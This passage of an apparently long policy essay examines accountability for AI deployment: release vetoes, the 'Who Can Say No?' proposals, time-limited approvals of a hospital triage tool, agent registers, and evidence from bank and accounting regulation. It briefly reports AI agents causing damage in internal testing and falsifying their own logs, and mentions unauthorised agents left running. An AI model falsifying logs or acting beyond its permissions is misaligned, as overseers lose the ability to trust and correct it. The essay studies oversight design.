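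None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that if findings have little influence on decisions, embedded evaluation "may not amount to much". A developer could give the findings more influence, and still control the release decision, by requiring the approver to respond in writing to the evaluators' latest findings before signing.

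### What "Who Can Say No?" asks for

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote *Who Can Say No?* in October 2026, partly in response to these pledges. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while that still makes a difference. They put three questions to every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

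1. Which people inside the organisation can refuse, and who is answerable for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI develops new AI too quickly for people to review it?

An organisation's answer must include a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop deployment that someone has used or tested. An organisation that has never stopped a deployment may say so. OpenAI's safety committee has a named chair and has used its power to delay a release, but it does not publish how often it has done so.

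The paper proposes three measures. One is a record, made before each consequential decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the organisation could still reverse course. Another is a supervisor inside each frontier developer who could halt a few listed actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Supervisors would be paid from a pooled fund so that no company pays its own.

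For the third measure, the developer publishes how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. The review doesn't have to be faster than the build, but a company that starts its next model while serious questions about the last one remain open builds up what the paper calls review debt. Each developer should publish a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step begins.

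A company could publish its records, times and rule next week without anyone else's agreement. The supervisor's veto would need a contract, and eventually a law, because a developer might leave a voluntary scheme if stopping a deployment would be expensive.

The paper gives no evidence that these measures would work at an AI company. It lists 50 older mechanisms, from juries to car recalls, but presents them as illustrations. Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may profit if companies adopt the idea.

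### Scapegoats and careless vetoes

One objection to naming an owner for every decision is that it gives the organisation someone to blame. If the triage hospital had named its data analyst as the owner, it could have dismissed her after a death and changed nothing else. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a review should judge the decision, not its outcome. If a manager disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic, the record should protect her even when things go badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging by results encourages people to avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

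That is the right standard, but reviewers who know that a patient died will find it hard to apply. It would help if they also reviewed a random sample of decisions that turned out well, without being told the outcome of any case. The named person must also have had the power to refuse and a budget to fix the problem, because without both she is a scapegoat, whatever her job description says.

The opposite worry is that a supervisor with a veto will use it too readily, since nobody blames her for a product that never existed. The paper's remedies are a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a quick right of appeal, and a published reason whenever someone overrides a stop. These limit the damage from a bad veto to perhaps a few days. They help less if the supervisor is too timid. Over several years, Switzerland's financial regulator used many of its broad powers over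 Credit Suisse, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### How long does an approval last?

Even a careful approval applies only to one version of a system, in one use, on evidence from one period. If the supplier of the triage tool updates it every six weeks, the hospital's eight-week trial will end on a different version from the one it started with. Frontier developers face the same problem. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in August or September 2026 and another in September or October. METR's 11-week study, which covered most of that time, examined the pace of research rather than the safety of each model, but a safety review of the same length would have been out of date before it ended.

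Repeating the full approval after every update is impractical. A hospital can instead keep a fixed set of past cases, run each new version on them, and require a new approval if the rankings change by more than an agreed amount. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets manufacturers of medical AI submit a plan of future changes, with the tests each must pass, and then make those changes without a new application.

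A deployer can only test an updated model if it knows that the model has changed. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to give notice of updates and to keep the old version available while the deployer tests the new one. A large bank can probably insist on this. A small hospital may have to accept the supplier's terms, in which case it should limit the tool to uses where a sudden change would do little harm.

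Some deployments escape approval because they happen inside the company, before release. The models that Anthropic's staff were using in METR's study were not available to the public, and OpenAI's agents caused most of their damage during internal training and testing. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models used externally and only "in some cases" to those used internally. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints are listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says Anthropic's equivalent has no binding terms on internal use. A developer should ask for approval when its own staff first give a model real work, because from then on the model can reach code, accounts and other people's systems.

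AI agents pose a separate problem because they can keep carrying out an instruction for years. Suppose a bank employee sets up an agent to warn customers about late payments. She changes jobs, the bank introduces a hardship scheme, and the agent keeps warning customers who now qualify for help. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unauthorised agents in use, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down agents they no longer needed. They call the figures rough because a vendor of control tools paid for the survey.

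One proposal is a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate monitoring system should record what the agent does, since OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs. The register should also name a person to take over when the agent's permission expires, because an abrupt stop can cause harm, for example if the agent orders a hospital's medicines.

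### An approval with an end date

Suppose the triage hospital has finished its silent trial, and the chief medical officer now approves a live one for about 200 patients a week. Her approval might read like this:

| Term | Text of the approval |
|---|---|
| Owner | The chief medical officer, by name, accepts the residual risk stated below. |
| Scope | Version 4.1 of the tool, on weekday day shifts, for patients with earlier records. Nurses rank everyone else by hand. |
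| Evidence | The silent trial found 17 dangerous rankings among 5,700 patients with earlier records. That is 0.3%, and the true rate could be as high as 0.45%. The nurses' rate is 0.5%. |
| Residual risk | About seven dangerous rankings in twelve weeks, some of which nurses may not catch. |
| Objection and reply | The senior triage nurse expects night staff to follow the ranking without question. Accepted: no use at night. |
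| Triggers for switching off | Eight dangerous rankings in four weeks; any change by the supplier without notice; a weekly monitoring report more than two days late. |
| Who can stop it | The nurse in charge of any shift can switch the tool off without asking. Only the chief medical officer can withdraw the approval or allow a restart, in writing. |
| Expiry | Twelve weeks after first use. The tool then goes off unless the chief medical officer signs a new approval. |

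The third trigger stops the tool if the analysts stop monitoring, perhaps because someone is ill or the budget has run out. Without that trigger, people could take a lack of reports to mean that there were no problems.

Stopping the tool is also easier than restarting it. A nurse who stops it by mistake only slows triage for a few hours, so she doesn't need to be sure something is wrong. The person who accepted the risk decides whether to restart it and has to give her reasons.

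Expiry dates can become a formality. A hospital with 40 AI tools and twelve-week approvals would face more than 170 renewals a year, and its managers would soon sign them unread. It could approve a tool for a year if the tool rarely changes and can do little harm, such as one that predicts missed appointments, and keep the twelve-week approvals for tools like this one. Each renewal should also require new evidence, because a manager who rereads the original test results has no reason to reach a different decision.

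## Does personal accountability lead to better decisions?

A hospital or bank that names one person to approve an AI system expects her to decide more carefully because she will have to answer for the decision. It expects her to ask harder questions, since a regulator may ask her the same ones, and to keep better records, since she may need them to defend the decision. British reformers reasoned the same way after the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had complained that senior bankers escaped accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making".

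Critics of personal accountability argue that a manager who fears being punished may order reports mainly to protect herself, or avoid hearing about a fault she would then have to fix. They also argue that her employer may blame her for something she couldn't control, and that able people may refuse the job. Researchers have tested most of these claims, though mainly through laboratory experiments and studies of banks and company accounts.

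### When people expect to justify themselves

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common finding was that people who are held accountable take longer to decide. They seem to think harder, though sometimes about the wrong things.

In *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and two colleagues found that participants who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved their own opinions towards those views. Those who didn't know, and had not yet taken a position, thought more flexibly and anticipated objections. Those who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort defending it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that this last reaction makes people "more extreme and more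 rigid".

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that only a few kinds of accountability make people more self-critical. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions.

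Many AI approvals do not meet these conditions. If the hospital's chief executive has already announced the triage tool, the chief medical officer knows which answer he wants. If she championed the purchase, asking her for reasons will probably lead her to defend the tool better. The hospital would do better to tell her before the first supplier demonstration that an outside reviewer will question her, and to announce nothing until she has decided.

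Experiments with professionals give mixed results. The Accountable Governance research project describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability improved the regulators' recall, and they did not give undue weight to whatever they had read last. But *Do the Right Thing* found a drawback in a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

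### More careful or just more cautious?

Suppose a bank's director of lending reviews 100 AI tools, 20 of which are unsafe. Fear of punishment could make her reject more of the unsafe ones without making her any better at recognising them. In the first two rows of the invented figures below, the ability to tell safe tools from unsafe ones is the same.

| Approver | Unsafe tools approved, out of 20 | Safe tools approved, out of 80 |
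|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 6 | 67 |
| More afraid of blame | 1 | 40 |
| No more afraid, but with better tests | 2 | 72 |

The frightened director prevents five bad deployments but also 27 good ones. That trade-off may be worthwhile if an unsafe tool could kill people, but probably not if it would only annoy customers. A regulator who counted only harmful deployments would miss the 27 good ones she prevented and conclude that her judgment had improved.

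In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2011) apply the same reasoning to intelligence analysts and call accountability "more mantra than panacea". When the evidence is ambiguous, pressure cannot eliminate mistakes, but it can change which ones analysts make. American agencies faced blame for failing to predict the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reporting weapons in Iraq that did not exist. Tetlock and Mellers call this swing from one error to the other ping-pong.

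Medicine offers evidence of defensive behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in American states that had limited doctors' malpractice liability with patients in states that had not. They estimated that the limits reduced spending by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Later estimates of the reduction have been smaller. But some of the tests that doctors ordered under threat of a lawsuit seem to have done little for patients. A manager who is nervous about approving an AI deployment could similarly commission reports that never influence her decision.

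Fear can also stop staff from reporting bad news. When Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital nursing units in the 1990s, she found that the best-led teams recorded more errors, not fewer as she had expected, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. If an accountable manager punishes staff for reporting problems, recorded incidents may therefore fall even though the AI tool is no safer.

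### Process or outcome?

A forum that questions a manager about a decision can judge how she made it or how it turned out. Psychologists have mostly favoured judging how the decision was made, because people who answer only for results become anxious and cling to failing projects. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested this advice in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile.

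The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to be scored on their accuracy, on the quality of their reasoning, or equally on both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Always answering "50%" to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. The averaged forecasts of the group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, against 0.30 for the group judged on both and 0.33 for the group judged on reasoning. Differences between individual forecasters were much smaller.

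The group judged on accuracy increased its lead during the year, perhaps because its members felt freer to drop methods that weren't working. But half of the reasoning score came from counts, such as the number of links a forecaster cited and news stories she opened. The researchers chose these measures because they had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, yet rewarding them did not produce the most accurate forecasts. A company that judges its approvers by the number of documents in the file could make a similar mistake.

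Judging people on their reasoning did help them share knowledge. When readers viewed comments from people judged on reasoning, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for comments from people judged on accuracy. This matters for approvers because their reasons must be useful to whoever reviews the tool next.

The experiment also included a group that was not accountable at all, and it scored much worse, at 0.41. But the researchers recruited that group separately and gave it no feedback, so accountability may not explain the whole difference.

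Forecasters could learn from up to 137 questions with clear answers. But a chief medical officer might approve three AI tools a year and never find out whether rejecting a fourth was a mistake. Her results are too few to separate skill from luck, which supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' view that a review should judge the decision rather than its outcome.

Results still matter when there are enough of them. When the chief medical officer approved the live trial, she predicted about seven dangerous rankings in twelve weeks. If one of the seven kills a patient, that doesn't show that she judged the evidence badly, because she had stated and accepted that risk. If the analysts count 20, something is wrong with the estimate, because even at 0.45%, the highest rate her approval allowed for, the chance of 20 or more would be less than 1%. The hospital should then investigate how the silent trial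 produced such a low figure.

Asking managers to record a numerical prediction therefore combines the two kinds of accountability, and makes it harder to invent an excuse later. But managers can manipulate results. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of the food company H. J. Heinz, where division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen from the previous year. The managers changed the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make earnings grow steadily, at a cost to the company. Someone other than the approver should therefore count the dangerous rankings.

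### What British banks told their regulator

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on interviews, regulatory data and a survey of 140 firms, 120 of which replied. Among senior managers who responded, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully changed the industry for the better, and 83% saw improvements in their own working practices or those of close colleagues. Firms mentioned clearer responsibilities and better handovers between executives.

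The PRA conceded that its survey should be read with caution because it regulates the firms it surveyed. A bank has little to gain by telling its supervisor that a flagship reform failed. In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid asked whether the PRA's optimism was premature and noted that the sample was less than 10% of about 1,500 financial institutions. The sample size is a minor problem, because 120 well-chosen firms can represent the rest. The larger problem is that the managers were assessing their own behaviour, and Reid's interviewees would discuss compliance only anonymously.

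The PRA also cited an independent survey of bank employees. In 2016, when the regime began, 58% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66% did. This is modest evidence of improvement from people with less reason to praise the regime, but other reforms took effect in those years and the group of employees surveyed changed.

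Half the firms in the PRA's survey reported that the regime had increased risk aversion. Some blamed unclear expectations about documentation, which supports the worry about defensive paperwork. The evidence of pointless paperwork is stronger below senior management, where firms must certify each year that certain staff are fit for their jobs. Several respondents to the HM Treasury consultation called the certificate a formality, and large firms reported doing thousands of individual assessments.

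Most firms (83%) said the regime had not made it difficult to fill senior posts. A few struggled to recruit heads of operations and chief risk officers, the two executives lawyers expect to draw attention when AI goes wrong. Some people the PRA consulted also found it hard to attract technology specialists from outside finance, though these specialists were in high demand anyway. The survey could not reach people who had declined a job without saying why. Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found that a reform in India that increased independent directors' personal liability deterred people from serving on boards.

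Regulators had punished few people by the time of the evaluation. The PRA had investigated 26 individuals since January 2016, and the completed cases mostly concerned breaches of older rules. In about four and a half years, firms reported only 16 cases of disciplining senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, although the PRA regulated about 7,850 senior management functions. The PRA itself thought this number modest. Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few sanctions regulators had imposed. In the best-known case, Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, lost £1.1 million in fines and bonus in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

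A small number of cases could mean that managers behave well or that regulators rarely catch misconduct. The PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervisors, and about 70% of supervisors said in 2019 that it had helped them hold individuals to account. If the PRA is right, a supervisor asking who is responsible for a problem may matter more than the remote chance of a fine. By 2026 the PRA was describing the regime as "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, but that describes its reputation, which is easier to establish than its effect on safety.

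To measure the regime's effect, economists would need to compare banks under it with similar banks outside it. The PRA's evaluation had no such comparison. The whole British banking sector joined the regime at once, while rules on pay and capital were also changing.

A cleaner comparison comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law changed. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compared banks whose managers married before the change with banks whose managers married after it. The managers in the second group had less to lose, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and suffered larger losses in the depression of the 1870s. This is good evidence that personal exposure can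 restrain bankers. But these bankers risked family money whenever their bank failed, whereas a British manager who took reasonable steps is not at fault.

### Signing the accounts in America

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They must also certify that they have set up controls to ensure important information reaches them, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a report she knows to be false can face up to 20 years in prison.

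Many companies responded by asking lower-level managers to certify their own parts of the accounts. This is probably the most useful feature to copy for AI, because an analyst who must sign a statement that she tested the tool on all kinds of patients has a reason to mention any group she left out. But the executive could also collect many signatures that protect her and learn nothing from them.

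Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. The company, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A criminal charge that depends on what an executive knew can give the executive a reason not to find out. The British test of reasonable steps avoids this problem better, because failing to ask can itself be a breach.

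Studies of the act's effects have had mixed results. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that before the act, American companies increasingly manipulated their earnings through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay. After the act, they did this less but made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such decisions are harder for an auditor to challenge and can do more damage to the business. An AI developer under pressure to certify its test results might similarly choose easier tests and report the results honestly.

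Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones, most of which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not cover. The American companies reduced their investment in research and equipment relative to the others and held more cash. This fits the idea that liability makes managers cautious, although some of the abandoned projects may not have been worth pursuing.

Neither study can isolate the effect of the signature. The same act created a new regulator for auditors, required companies to assess their internal controls and strengthened audit committees. Enron's auditor had also collapsed, and stock exchanges were tightening their own rules. A decade later, Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that nobody could reliably calculate the act's net benefit, partly because it applied to nearly every listed company at about the same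 time.

An earlier order comes closer to testing certification alone. In June 2002 the securities regulator told the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no unusual movement in share prices when the executives certified. Beverly Hirtle (2006), who studied only bank holding companies, found that prices rose when executives certified early, possibly because outsiders find banks' accounts hard to judge. AI systems are also hard to judge, so a credible signature might be informative. But share prices reflect what investors learned about existing accounts, so neither study shows whether executives made better decisions afterwards.

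### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and handed control to pilots who were used to relying on it.

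A later case fits her description well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She was at fault, but Uber had relied on a bored person to stay alert for hours. Investigators also found that the company had reduced the crew from two people to one and done too little to prevent inattention, and that its software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

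Elish wrote about operators, who usually have less control than a senior manager. The manager can refuse a deployment, ask for tests or limit how a system is used, so blaming her is often fair. But she may have less power than her title suggests. Suppose the chief medical officer approves the triage tool after the board has signed a five-year contract, the supplier won't reveal how the tool works, and the chief executive has refused to pay for a trial. If the hospital dismisses her after a death, she has served as a crumple zone for the board and the supplier. To make this visible, the hospital's records should show what she asked for and who turned her down.

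A manager can also set someone else up to take the blame. If a risk form lists "nurse can overrule" as the main safeguard, the manager can later say that the nurse should have overruled the tool. Personal accountability makes this more tempting, because the manager now needs protection too. A manager who never checked that nurses could catch the tool's mistakes should be responsible for the ones they miss.

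### How far this applies to AI

None of these studies measured whether naming an accountable manager made AI deployments safer. The closest experiments studied people who use automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students fly a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance were less likely to follow its mistakes. In an earlier study of professional pilots by the same researchers and others, imposing accountability made no difference, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Selecting conscientious people may therefore matter as much as imposing accountability on them.

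The comparison with company accounts is also weakened by the difficulty of verifying claims about AI risk. A finance chief can check a cash balance against a bank statement, and somebody can usually prove later that false accounts were false, but nobody can check a developer's claim that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping with a catastrophic attack. An executive who had to certify that a model was "safe" would be guessing, or would rely on lawyers to define the word. She could more usefully certify which tests the staff ran, the results and which known weaknesses remain. The British offences for self-driving vehicles similarly concern what a company discloses.

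AI products also change faster than regulators can investigate. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer five years after the bank's failed migration. In that time, a frontier developer may replace its models many times, and the executive who approved the first may have moved to a competitor. The prospect of a penalty years later can still deter her, but she will learn little from it in time for the next release. Rapid releases also make it more likely that she has promised a launch date before she sees the evidence. If she has, the experiments suggest that she will put her effort into defending that date.

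Hospitals' dependence on vendors further weakens the comparison. HealthSouth's chief executive could have ordered an inspection of his own company's books, but a hospital can't order an inspection of a vendor's model. Threatening the chief medical officer with penalties won't change that, although it may lead her to reject vendors who refuse to answer questions. A large hospital group could use the threat of rejection to demand a signed statement of the model's known limitations.

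Accountability may work better for AI than for most management decisions when errors are frequent and measurable. A lending tool makes thousands of decisions a year, and the bank later learns which borrowers failed to repay. The director of lending can record her predictions and compare them with the results every quarter, which gives her some of the feedback that helped the forecasters improve. The bank won't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid unless it also lends to a small random sample of them.
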